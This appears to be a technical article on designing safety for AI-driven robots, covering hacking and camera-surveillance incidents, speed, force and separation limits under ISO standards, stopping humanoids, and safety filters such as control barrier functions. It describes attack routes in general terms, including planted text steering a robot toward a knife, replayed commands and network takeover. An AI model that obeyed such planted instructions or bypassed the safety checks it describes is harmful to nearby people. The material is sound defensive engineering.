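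In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more routes to full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the G1. One of them reached the computer that controls the robot's locomotion. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed software release that fixes either flaw. These disclosures are not reports of injuries, but they show that takeover is a realistic scenario for designers to consider.

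A limit that is only a setting on the compromised computer offers no protection, because the intruder can change it. The example robot needs a separate safety controller that measures the arm's speed itself, can cut power to the motors, and does not accept new settings over the network.

Attackers can also cause harm without full control of the robot. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a robot without a fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely if someone jams its wireless link. The controller should therefore stop the robot when new commands stop arriving. If the example robot's controller waits for five missing commands, or 0.25 seconds, the tool can travel 25 cm before it starts to brake. A shorter wait reduces this distance but causes more false stops on a poor connection.

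An attacker could also resend an old command that was safe when the system issued it but is dangerous now that someone is in the way. An expiry time on each command would prevent this. False status messages can convince a remote supervisor that all is well while the robot is behaving dangerously, so people near the robot need a way to stop it that does not depend on the network.

### Surveillance through the robot's sensors

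A robot can cause harm without moving if a stranger can see through its camera. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials also gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones and maps from nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He disclosed the flaw through journalists. DJI says it had already found the problem in an internal review and fixed it with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February.

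Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes a flaw that could let an attacker use one Shark vacuum to access the cameras and home maps of others and send them commands. The attacker would first need physical access to one vacuum. The researcher who found the flaw saw about 673,000 devices respond in a way that suggested they accept such commands, although this does not prove that all of them are vulnerable. The researcher notified the manufacturer in March 2026, but it had not released a fix when Digital Trends published the article.

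Perlo and colleagues note that a mobile robot can collect information that a fixed camera cannot, because it moves from room to room and carries more kinds of sensor. Their taxonomy gives informational harm more prominence than the others discussed here. Designers who consider only injuries could miss this kind of harm.

Limits on a robot's motors would not protect the data it collects, so the constraints must apply to the data itself. Each robot's credentials should give access only to that robot, images should stay on the device where possible, and cameras should be off when the current task does not need them. Turning cameras off can conflict with safety, because a robot needs to detect people to avoid them. A sensor that measures only distance can help detect people while revealing less about them than a camera would.

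Logging creates a similar conflict. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that without tamper-evident logs, nobody can determine after an accident whether the cause was an instruction, the model's plan, a sensor or an intruder. Video would make the logs more informative but give an intruder more to steal. For the example robot, a reasonable compromise is to log every command, plan and safety stop, and keep images only from the seconds before a stop.

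### From scenario to constraint

To turn a scenario into a requirement, the designer first identifies the movement that would cause the harm, then finds a level of the control chain with enough information to distinguish it from a harmless one. If several levels qualify, the one closest to the motors is usually the best choice, because fewer faults and attacks can bypass it. The designer then writes a testable constraint and records the remaining risk.

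The table applies this to the example robot:

| Scenario | Hazardous movement | Where the system can detect it | Constraint | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors bring children to an open day | The arm swings into a child | Safety circuit with a person sensor | Stop when anyone comes too close, except during a slow handover | The sensor misses a small child |
| A worker covers the sensor | The arm moves at full speed near people | Safety circuit, through a self-test | No working speed without a valid sensor signal | The worker finds another way round |
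| "Bring it quickly" | A fast swing with a heavy object | Single command | A maximum speed that no instruction can change | The object slips at a permitted speed |
| A user orders the robot to hit someone | The arm moves towards a person | Plan, single command and safety circuit | Plan check, distance limit and force limit | Light contact that still frightens someone |
| A user sends a harmful substance to a colleague | None: a slow, smooth delivery | Plan | Only listed objects, users and recipients | Someone refills a listed bottle |
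| A planted text asks for a knife | The arm picks up a blade | Plan | Only authenticated users may set goals | False information that looks like ordinary facts |
| An intruder takes over the main computer | Anything the motors can do | Safety circuit on separate hardware | Speed and force limits that the network cannot change | Slow, deliberate harm |
| A stranger opens the camera | None | Access control for data | Separate credentials for each robot | A dishonest user with valid access |

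Unlike the other physical scenarios, the harmful delivery is one that no limit on motion can stop. Suppose a colleague has asked for water and a user sends the robot with an open cup of clear drain cleaner. The robot covers the 3 m to the colleague in 12 seconds at 0.25 m/s, with its speed and force well within their limits. The person sensor cannot flag the approach as a fault, because the robot has to come close to hand anything over.

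Safety depends on the cup's contents, and the plan is the only level in the chain that includes any information about them. That information may be wrong, because a camera can't reliably distinguish two clear liquids. A permission rule that lets the robot hand over only sealed bottles from a particular shelf reduces the problem, because a user can no longer give it an arbitrary cup. But the rule also prevents the robot from bringing anyone a fresh glass of water.

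### Misuse that nobody listed

One objection to this method is that nobody can list every misuse of a machine that accepts any sentence. Alexander Robey, whose research Penn Engineering describes, says that shutting robots down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because designers could anticipate most risks. Robots controlled by AI respond to many more kinds of input. Ma and colleagues argue that checks before a movement are fundamentally insufficient, because the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another.

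Limits that apply whatever the motive, such as those enforced close to the motor, answer part of this objection. An arm with a locked joint can't reach over a barrier, and a robot without permission to handle knives doesn't need to recognise every story a user might tell to get one. Such limits can reduce the harm from misuse that nobody foresaw, as long as neither the attacker nor the model can change them.

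However, a motion limit restricts only the energy of the robot, not the energy of the things it touches. A gentle push can open a gas tap or tip a pan of hot oil off a stove. Permissions can cover some of these objects, but this again relies on the designer having thought of them.

Ma and colleagues point out that a series of steps can be unsafe even if each step is safe by itself. The example robot might put one box after another beside a fire exit until nobody can get out. A check on single commands would allow every movement, so the system also needs a rule about the result, such as keeping a marked area clear.

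Designers also need scenarios to set the values of fixed limits. A contact force that an adult's arm can tolerate may injure a child's face, so the designer has to decide whether children could be near the robot before choosing the force limit. An incomplete list of scenarios can still be useful if it includes the most vulnerable people and the most dangerous objects the robot is likely to encounter.

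For everything else, the safest default is to refuse any object or task not on a permitted list, although this makes the robot less flexible. But if the robot refuses too many harmless requests, staff will look for ways to switch the check off.

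## Fixed limits on speed, force and reach, and how a robot stops

A fixed limit is a value an engineer sets before the robot starts work, such as a top speed of 1.0 m/s. Some fixed limits take only a few lines of code, but others need separate hardware because they must still work when the main computer has failed.

### Limits on the command

The simplest limit is a clamp. It replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value:

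output = min(max(command, lower bound), upper bound)

If the VLA on the example robot commands 1.4 m/s, the clamp outputs 1.0 m/s. A command of 0.6 m/s goes through unchanged.

A tool's velocity has three components, and clamping each one separately can leave the combined speed above the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.0 m/s and the model commands 1.2 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the side, a combined speed of 1.3 m/s. Clamping each component to 1.0 m/s reduces only the forward speed. The tool still moves at 1.12 m/s, and its direction changes by about 4 degrees, which could matter if the model was steering around something. Dividing both components by 1.3 keeps the direction and brings the speed to exactly 1.0 m/s.

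A clamp still lets the command jump from zero to full speed in one step. A rate limit prevents this by limiting how much each new command can differ from the previous output. If the example robot may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² and its commands are 0.05 seconds apart, its speed can change by at most 0.2 m/s per command, so it needs five commands to reach full speed. A rate limit also smooths the jump that can occur between one batch of VLA commands and the next.

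The same limit can make braking dangerously slow. If an engineer chooses 1 m/s² for gentle movement and also applies it to braking, the arm needs 1 second and 50 cm to stop from full speed. At 4 m/s² it needs 0.25 seconds and 12.5 cm. A stop command therefore has to bypass the rate limit or have its own higher limit.

### Limits on reach and torque

A joint limit compares the measured angle of a joint with a permitted range and blocks or stops movement beyond it. Engineers can also fit mechanical stops to the robot, as *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes. A mechanical stop works even if all the software fails.

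A workspace limit restricts where the robot's tool can go. The software calculates the tool's position from the joint angles and compares it with a boundary. In *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm*, researchers confined an arm to a region above the cutting board to keep it a safe distance from the person working beside it. They also limited the speed and torque of the joints.

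The robot has to slow down before it reaches the boundary. Leaving aside delays, its highest permitted speed at a distance d from the boundary is:

v = √(2ad)

Here a is the braking deceleration. With 3 cm left, the example robot's tool may move at no more than 0.49 m/s. The software also has to check the elbow and anything the gripper is holding, because a held broom can cross a boundary long before the gripper does.

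A torque limit caps how hard a joint can turn. Since torque is proportional to current, the motor drive can enforce the limit by capping the current. The force this allows depends on the distance from the joint, because force equals torque divided by distance. A joint that delivers 30 newton-metres pushes with 50 newtons at 60 cm but 150 newtons at 20 cm, so a hand caught close to the joint is in more danger than one at the end of the arm.

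The designer can't choose a very low torque limit, because the motors also have to hold up the arm and its load. The robot can instead measure the contact force with a sensor, or estimate it from the joint torques, and stop the arm when the force exceeds a threshold. By then contact has begun, so the arm's speed and mass still determine how hard it hits.

### When commands stop arriving

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a new command arrives and triggers a stop if it runs out. With the 0.25-second wait suggested earlier, the example robot's tool travels up to 37.5 cm before stopping, including 12.5 cm of braking.

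A watchdog detects missing commands but not wrong ones. It can also miss a crash of the model if another program keeps resending the model's last command, because the timer then never runs out. Each command should therefore contain a counter that only the model's software advances, and the watchdog should ignore any command whose counter has not changed.

### Ordinary software and safety-rated controllers

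Clamps and rate limits usually run in ordinary software, which can crash. A safety-rated controller is separate electronics that can detect its own faults and stop the machine. It measures what the robot is actually doing and triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt, when a measurement exceeds a limit. It usually doesn't change the robot's commands.

Robots often need both a clamp, which keeps normal movement within the limit, and a safety-rated monitor, which stops the robot if the clamp fails. Designers usually set the clamp slightly below the monitored limit so that a small overshoot does not halt the robot.

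| Limit | What goes in | What comes out | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | A command and its permitted range | The nearest permitted value | Ordinary software, with a safety-rated speed monitor behind it |
| Rate limit | The new command and the previous output | A command with a limited change | Ordinary software |
| Joint and workspace limits | Measured joint angles | Permission to move, or a stop | Ordinary software for planning, safety-rated software or mechanical stops as backup |
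| Torque and force limits | Torque command, motor current or force reading | A capped torque, or a stop | Motor drive, and a safety-rated monitor where contact with people is possible |
| Watchdog | Arrival times and counters of commands | A stop | Ordinary software, or a safety-rated controller if people depend on it |

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The new edition treats monitored speed, software limits on movement, and limits on stopping time and distance as safety functions. It also requires their settings to be protected. One method is a checksum, a number calculated from all the settings, which shows whether anyone has altered them.

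A safety function also has to be reliable. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades reliability in five performance levels from a to e. Each level covers a range of average probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the safety function can no longer protect people, whether or not anyone is injured. The range is 0.1 to 1 in a million for level d and 3 to 10 in a million for level b.

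These probabilities add up in a large fleet. A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year work 4 million hours in total, so at the upper end of level d, about four of them would have a dangerous failure of a given safety function every year.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires performance level d for most industrial robots. It accepts level b for Class I robots, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kg and which cannot exceed 50 newtons or 0.25 m/s. The example robot's arm moves at 1.0 m/s, so the robot does not qualify as Class I. A performance level also does not measure whether the limit itself is sensible. For example, a level d speed monitor set to 3 m/s will still allow a robot to move at 2.9 m/s next to a person.

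### Keeping a distance from people

Speed and separation monitoring protects people by making sure the robot can always stop before it reaches them. The robot must stay at least the protective separation distance away from people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* takes the calculation of this distance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people. Hartmann and colleagues report that the calculation is now a binding part of ISO 10218.

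In a simplified form with constant braking, the distance is:

S = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + C

Here w is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed towards the person, t is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, and a is the braking deceleration. C is the combined allowance for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches past the sensor before the system detects it.

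The example robot has a detection time of 0.1 seconds and decelerates at 4 m/s². The person walks at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in safety standards, and the allowances total 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach during detection and braking | 0.56 m | 0.26 m |
| Robot's travel during detection | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.125 m | 0.008 m |
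| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | about 0.99 m | about 0.49 m |

Cutting the robot's speed to a quarter only halves the required distance from the person, because most of the remaining distance comes from the person's movement and the allowances. Even for an almost motionless robot, the formula gives 0.36 m. A robot has to move closer than that to place an object in somebody's hand, so the last part of a handover needs a different method.

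The formula can also give the highest safe speed at a measured distance, which is how *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it:

v = √(w² + (at)² + 2a(S − C)) − at − w

When a person is 0.7 m away, the formula allows the example robot to move at 0.59 m/s. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule that uses a laser scanner with two zones. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone and runs at normal speed when the outer zone is clear. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. If the example robot's boundaries are at 0.36 m and 0.99 m, the rule allows about 0.54 m/s at 0.7 m, slightly less than the formula does.

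The result depends heavily on the inputs. For a UR5, a widely used industrial arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. The arm moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. If it brakes evenly, these figures give a distance of about 0.35 m. If people were assumed to move at the usual 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 0.53 m.

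The example robot needs a distance of about 1.48 m from someone running towards it at 3 m/s. If a heavy load halves the arm's deceleration, the distance for a walking person rises to a similar 1.51 m. Hartmann and colleagues explain that robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance must therefore come with measured stopping data for several speeds, loads and arm extensions. The robot can keep these distances only if the sensor detects the person.

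### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but limits how hard it can do so. According to IBF Solutions, the standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, the robot bumps into a body part that can move away.

ISO/TS 15066 set force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the values. The pressure limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults with increasing pressure until it hurt. These limits therefore mark the onset of pain, well below the pressure that causes serious injury, but the study did not include children.

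A force limit also determines a maximum speed. The calculation treats the body region as a spring that has to absorb the energy of the impact:

v = F / √(mk)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m is the combined mass, rh/(r + h), where r is the robot's moving mass and h is the mass of the body region. Suppose a robot with a moving mass of 10 kg hits a person's chest, for which the permitted force is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the body mass is 40 kg. The combined mass is 8 kg, so the arm may move at up to 0.63 m/s, and at that speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules. A 5 kg load in the gripper lowers the permitted speed to 0.54 m/s.

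Pressure matters as much as force when the contact area is small. A padded surface that presses with 50 newtons over 10 cm² produces 5 newtons per square centimetre, while an edge of 0.1 cm² pressing with the same force produces 500. A force limit that makes a bare gripper safe can therefore still be dangerous when the gripper holds a knife.

The 2025 edition requires force and pressure measurements for robots that rely on this method. Hartmann and colleagues say that the engineers who install the robot rely on experience to choose where to measure, and suggest that simulation could help find the critical points. Choosing these points is harder for a robot with a learned controller, because its path can differ every time. A sensible approach is to measure at the worst position, speed and load that the fixed limits allow, regardless of which path the robot is likely to take.

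### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens to the motors | Effect on the example robot's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose power immediately | Mechanical brakes or friction stop it, and nothing controls its path |
| 1 | They brake under power and then lose power | It stops within 12.5 cm, after which mechanical brakes hold it |
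| 2 | They brake under power and keep it | It stops within 12.5 cm, and the motors hold it |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop lets the robot resume quickly after a short interruption, but its motors still have power and can start moving again by mistake. The safety controller therefore has to check that the robot stays still, a function that ISO 10218 calls monitored standstill.

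Modern motor drives usually cut power to the motor with a function called safe torque off. It blocks the signals that switch current into the motor, so the motor can't produce torque even though the drive remains connected to the supply. Safe torque off doesn't brake the motor, so a raised arm without a mechanical brake sinks under its own weight.

A weakness of category 1 stops is that the braking often relies on the same motor control that may have caused the problem. A common solution is to have the safety controller cut the power a fixed time after braking starts, whether or not the arm has stopped.

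### When a stop causes harm

Cutting the power can create a new hazard, because a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load, which could be a heavy box above someone's foot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires the arm to hold a safe position after a power failure and also covers whether the gripper retains its load. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps its load when the power is cut.

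Holding on can be just as harmful if the robot has trapped someone. Brakes that lock an arm in place also keep a hand pinned beneath it, so people nearby need a way to release the arm without motor power.

Even a controlled stop can hurt someone. When the example robot brakes at 4 m/s², the surface of any liquid it carries tilts by about 22 degrees. In a pan 28 cm wide, hot oil rises nearly 6 cm at the front edge and may spill over. A gentler stop would keep the oil in the pan but need more distance. The designer could lower the top speed for open containers, but the system would then need information about what the robot is carrying.

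The right response therefore depends on the task, and designers have to choose it before something goes wrong. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams should define approved exit states for robots that lose their authorisation to act.

### Stopping a robot on two legs

The problem is greatest for humanoids. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans explains that cutting power to a walking humanoid removes its ability to catch itself, so an ordinary category 0 stop may be more dangerous than the original hazard. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controllers for such machines, but the physics supports his point. A 129 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases more than 1,100 joules when it falls. Only part of this would reach a person underneath, but the limit calculated above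 for the chest was 1.6 joules.

The other stop categories do not solve the problem by themselves. The robot loses power after a category 1 stop, so it can still fall over. After a category 2 stop it keeps power but may have to make constant small movements to stay upright, which is hard to reconcile with a check that nothing moves.

*Built for the Real World*, by the American manufacturer Agility Robotics, describes an early version of its humanoid robot Digit that had a safety controller outside the robot. When communication failed, the robot fell. A watchdog can likewise create a hazard if its only response is to cut the power.

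The company then added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which also works when communication fails. The controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every robot in the field behind physical barriers.

In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a robot designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. Sitting lowers its centre of mass, so it doesn't have as far to fall. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the robot's response depends on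 the kind of human presence it detects. The aim is to avoid shutting down suddenly and then restarting.

There is not yet any evidence that this works outside the company. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that the first customers should get access in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA, which supplies the safety computer, says the two companies will check the software against ISO 13849 and other standards before an outside body certifies it. Sitting down also takes time and working legs, so it cannot help if the robot suddenly loses power. Because the robot uses AI to detect people, the safety function may need independent assessment under EU rules on machine learning.

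Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes a different solution in 4NE1, an 80 kg humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics. When 4NE1 detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, which should keep it from toppling sideways onto someone. This account comes from the company's founder, who gives no test results. Dexmate, an American company, instead uses a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. This gives its robot a low centre of mass, and the company says it will not fall.

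Manufacturers told Mint they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously injured or killed someone. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work near people and many industrial ones are kept behind barriers.

The standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. ISO lists it as a committee draft, one stage further than in 2025, when it was a working draft. Mint reports that ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028, more than a year after the first customers are due to receive Digit 5.

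### What fixed limits miss

Most fixed limits apply to one command or one measurement at a time, so they would not stop the example robot from blocking a fire exit box by box. They also would not stop it from moving a heavy jar off a shelf above somebody's desk in ten gentle pushes of 3 cm each, and a lower speed limit would only delay the fall.

Separate speed limits can also fail in combination. If the robot's base drives forwards at 0.8 m/s while the arm reaches forwards at 1.0 m/s, the tool approaches a person at 1.8 m/s. The base and arm may each be within their own limits, but the separation distance of 0.99 m was calculated for a total of 1.0 m/s and is too short. The safety controller has to add the two speeds before it checks them against any limit or separation distance.

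The other problem is lost time. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers typically set one constant speed that would be safe in the worst possible collision at that workplace. If the example robot always moved its arm at 0.25 m/s, an 80 cm movement would take about 3.3 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds at full speed. Over 1,000 such movements in a shift, the robot would lose 37 minutes, much of it when nobody was near.

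Speed and separation monitoring recovers some of this time, but it also relies on worst-case assumptions. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual assumption that people move at a constant speed, because it causes unnecessary stops. They propose a filter that also accounts for a person's acceleration.

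Bivans likewise argues that present systems are cautious because they have little information about the robot's surroundings and goals. More information would allow faster movement, but it would also give the safety system more ways to be wrong. For example, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people stand in a robot's work area and uses the data to propose new safety zones, which could save space and time. But a visitor could still stand somewhere people usually don't, so an engineer has to check the new zones against the worst case.

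## Safety filters: correcting a command before it is carried out

A safety filter checks each command the learned controller proposes and changes it only as much as needed to keep the robot in the safe set, meaning the states of the robot and its surroundings that the designer has declared acceptable. A state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and distances to nearby objects. The filter therefore takes the situation into account, whereas a fixed speed limit is the same whether the nearest obstacle is 3 m or 3 cm away.

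### The barrier condition

The designer describes the safe set with a function h of the state x. The robot is in the safe set when

h(x) ≥ 0

and on its boundary when h is exactly zero. If the example robot's tool is moving towards a fixed obstacle, the simplest choice for h is the distance d between them.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo worked out the condition for a system to stay in such a set, which is that h must not be falling whenever the system is on the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces today's barrier methods back to this result. The condition alone is of little use on a robot, because the tool could travel at full speed until it touched the obstacle and would then have to stop instantly. Some later methods required that h never fall, which is too strict because the tool could then never approach anything.

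Modern filters limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, that equals zero when h is zero. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. If the robot has at least one command that satisfies the condition in each state, h is a control barrier function (CBF).

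The simplest α multiplies h by a constant, so α(h) = αh. The fastest permitted fall is then dh/dt = −αh, which gives an exponential curve:

h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt)

This curve approaches zero but never reaches it. Permitted commands keep h on or above the curve, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

The condition also returns the robot to the safe set if an error pushes it out. Ames, Coogan and colleagues consider this important because of noise and modelling errors. Suppose the designer puts the boundary 5 cm in front of the obstacle, so that h = d − 0.05, and a bump moves the tool to 3 cm from the obstacle. Then h is −0.02, and with α = 2 per second the tool must back away at 0.04 m/s or more.

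### Choosing the closest permitted command

For each proposed command p, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command u that it sends on:

minimise ‖u − p‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

In many robot models dh/dt depends linearly on the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve within one control cycle. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this method with cars in mind. If there is only one condition and the command has no limits, a direct formula gives the answer.

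When the example robot's tool moves towards the obstacle at speed v, the distance falls at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes:

v ≤ αd

Suppose α is 2 per second and the VLA keeps commanding 0.6 m/s. At 0.40 m the limit is 0.8 m/s, so the command passes. The filter starts to slow the tool at 0.30 m, and by 0.10 m it has cut the speed to 0.2 m/s. The tool takes 0.55 seconds to cover those 20 cm, compared with 0.33 seconds without the filter.

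A smaller α makes the robot more cautious but raises the benign intervention rate. With α = 1 per second, the filter would intervene from 0.60 m onwards, even if the VLA would have stopped in time on its own.

The filter changes only the dangerous part of the motion. Suppose the VLA outputs a command to move at 0.6 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways when the tool is 0.10 m from an obstacle straight ahead. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone. Scaling the whole command down to a third would also slow the sideways movement, which might be taking the tool around the obstacle.

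A real arm can hit things with its elbow or with an object in its gripper. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore places many points on the arm's surface and adds one condition per point to the quadratic program. It also enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points, because the arm could still touch something between two of them, and adds points around any object the gripper picks up. AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues built for VLAs, also uses a control barrier function.

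### When the robot cannot brake in time

If α is too large, the filter can allow speeds from which the robot cannot stop in time. With α = 10 per second, the rule allows 1.0 m/s at a distance of 0.10 m. The example robot brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 0.125 m to stop from that speed, so the tool hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s even under full braking.

The theorem is still correct, but its model of the robot is wrong. With h = d and speed as the command, the calculation assumes that the tool can change speed instantly. To follow the limit v = αd exactly, the tool has to decelerate at αv, which is 10 m/s² here. The robot can decelerate at only 4 m/s² and its top speed is 1.0 m/s, so α can be at most 4 per second.

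Delay lowers this value further. Suppose α is 4, the distance measurement is 0.1 seconds old, and the next command is up to 0.05 seconds away. At full speed, the filter first intervenes when the measured distance is 25 cm. The tool may travel another 15 cm before it starts to brake, which leaves 10 cm for a stop that takes 12.5 cm. With α = 2, the filter intervenes at 50 cm, which leaves enough room.

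The time between checks also matters. If the tool moves at the maximum allowed speed for the T seconds between checks, it covers a fraction αT of the remaining distance. With α = 2 and a check every 0.05 seconds, that is 10%. But if the filter checked only once per batch of eight commands, or every 0.4 seconds, even α = 3 would be dangerous. With 30 cm remaining, the rule would allow 0.9 m/s, and the tool would travel 36 cm before the next check.

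Engineers can account for this by putting the condition on the next state:

h(next) ≥ γh(now)

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, with γ at least 0 and below 1. For α = 2 and checks every 0.05 seconds, γ is 0.9, so at least 90% of the previous distance must remain after each step.

A better solution to the braking problem is to include the braking distance in h:

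h = d − v²/(2a)

At 0.10 m and 1.0 m/s, h is now −0.025, so the state is outside the safe set and the filter has to slow the tool earlier. The highest safe speed at that distance is 0.89 m/s if the robot reacts instantly and 0.48 m/s if it takes 0.15 seconds.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a general version of this method. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest margin the robot would have during the manoeuvre if it started now. Under mild mathematical conditions, this gives a valid barrier. They also cover robots whose commands are torques, which change the speed first and the distance only later. For these robots, dh/dt does not contain the command when h = d, so the filter must also place conditions on higher derivatives of h.

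### Reachability analysis: when harm becomes unavoidable

Reachability analysis computes the states from which the robot can no longer avoid harm. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) calls these states the backward reachable set.

The designer first specifies the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as the tool touching the obstacle. A margin function ℓ is negative in this set and positive outside it. The computation then works backwards. It marks a state as doomed if every available command leads to failure or to another doomed state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In a formula:

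V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

Here f is a model of the robot that predicts the next state from the current state x and the command u. V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. A negative V means failure is certain.

When the tool is 0.10 m away and moving at 1.0 m/s, it has not touched anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. At 0.8 m/s from the same distance, it needs 8 cm to stop, so V is 2 cm and the robot can still avoid the collision.

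While the robot works, the filter predicts the state after each proposed command and looks up V for that state. If V is high enough, the command passes. Otherwise the filter substitutes the command that leads to the highest V. In theory the threshold can be zero, but *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) notes that engineers often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays.

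The calculation is easy for one distance and one speed, because a grid with 100 values for each has only 10,000 states. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so a grid this fine would have 10²⁴ states, even without obstacles. Exact reachability analysis is therefore practical only for small models.

### Simplex: always keeping a way out

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. On the example robot, the backup could brake at 4 m/s² until everything stands still. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe a filter that works on the same principle:

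1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts the state the robot would be in after that command.
3. From this state, it simulates the backup controller until the robot reaches a state where it can safely remain.
4. If the simulated run contains no harm, the proposed command goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

This keeps the robot safe because a command passes only if the backup could still rescue the robot afterwards. If a later command fails the test, the filter can still use the rescue it found in the previous step.

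Suppose the tool is 0.20 m from the obstacle, moving at 0.6 m/s, and the VLA commands it to accelerate to 0.8 m/s. After one command of 0.05 seconds, the tool would be 0.165 m away and need 0.08 m to brake, so the filter accepts the command. The VLA then commands 1.0 m/s. The tool would end up 0.12 m away but need 0.125 m to brake, so the filter rejects the command. If the backup brakes to a standstill, the tool stops 0.085 m from the obstacle.

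Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking a dangerous command is not enough. An AI system driving towards an obstacle at high speed can cause an accident by refusing to steer. The researchers tested filters with a learned recovery policy on language-model agents in simulated driving and online shopping, so their results do not establish how well such filters work on physical robots. But the argument also applies to a humanoid robot, whose backup controller may have to sit it down rather than just block the command.

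Engineers can replace the VLA without reverifying the backup, as long as the robot's body, loads and surroundings stay within the limits they assumed when they verified it. But the software that predicts the next state and switches between controllers has to be as trustworthy as the backup, because the backup can't prevent an unsafe action if that software fails to activate it.

### Cost, caution and prior knowledge

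| | Barrier filter | Exact reachability | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | Find a valid h, often by hand | A large computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Design and verify a backup controller |
| Work for each command | A small quadratic program | Look up V for the predicted state | Simulate the backup, or check a region computed in advance |
| Conservatism | Depends on h and α | Lowest: intervenes only when it has to | Rejects every state that this particular backup cannot rescue |
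| What the designer must know | The robot's dynamics, its motor limits and the safe set | The robot's dynamics, its motor limits and the failure set | How the robot moves under the backup, and where it can safely remain |

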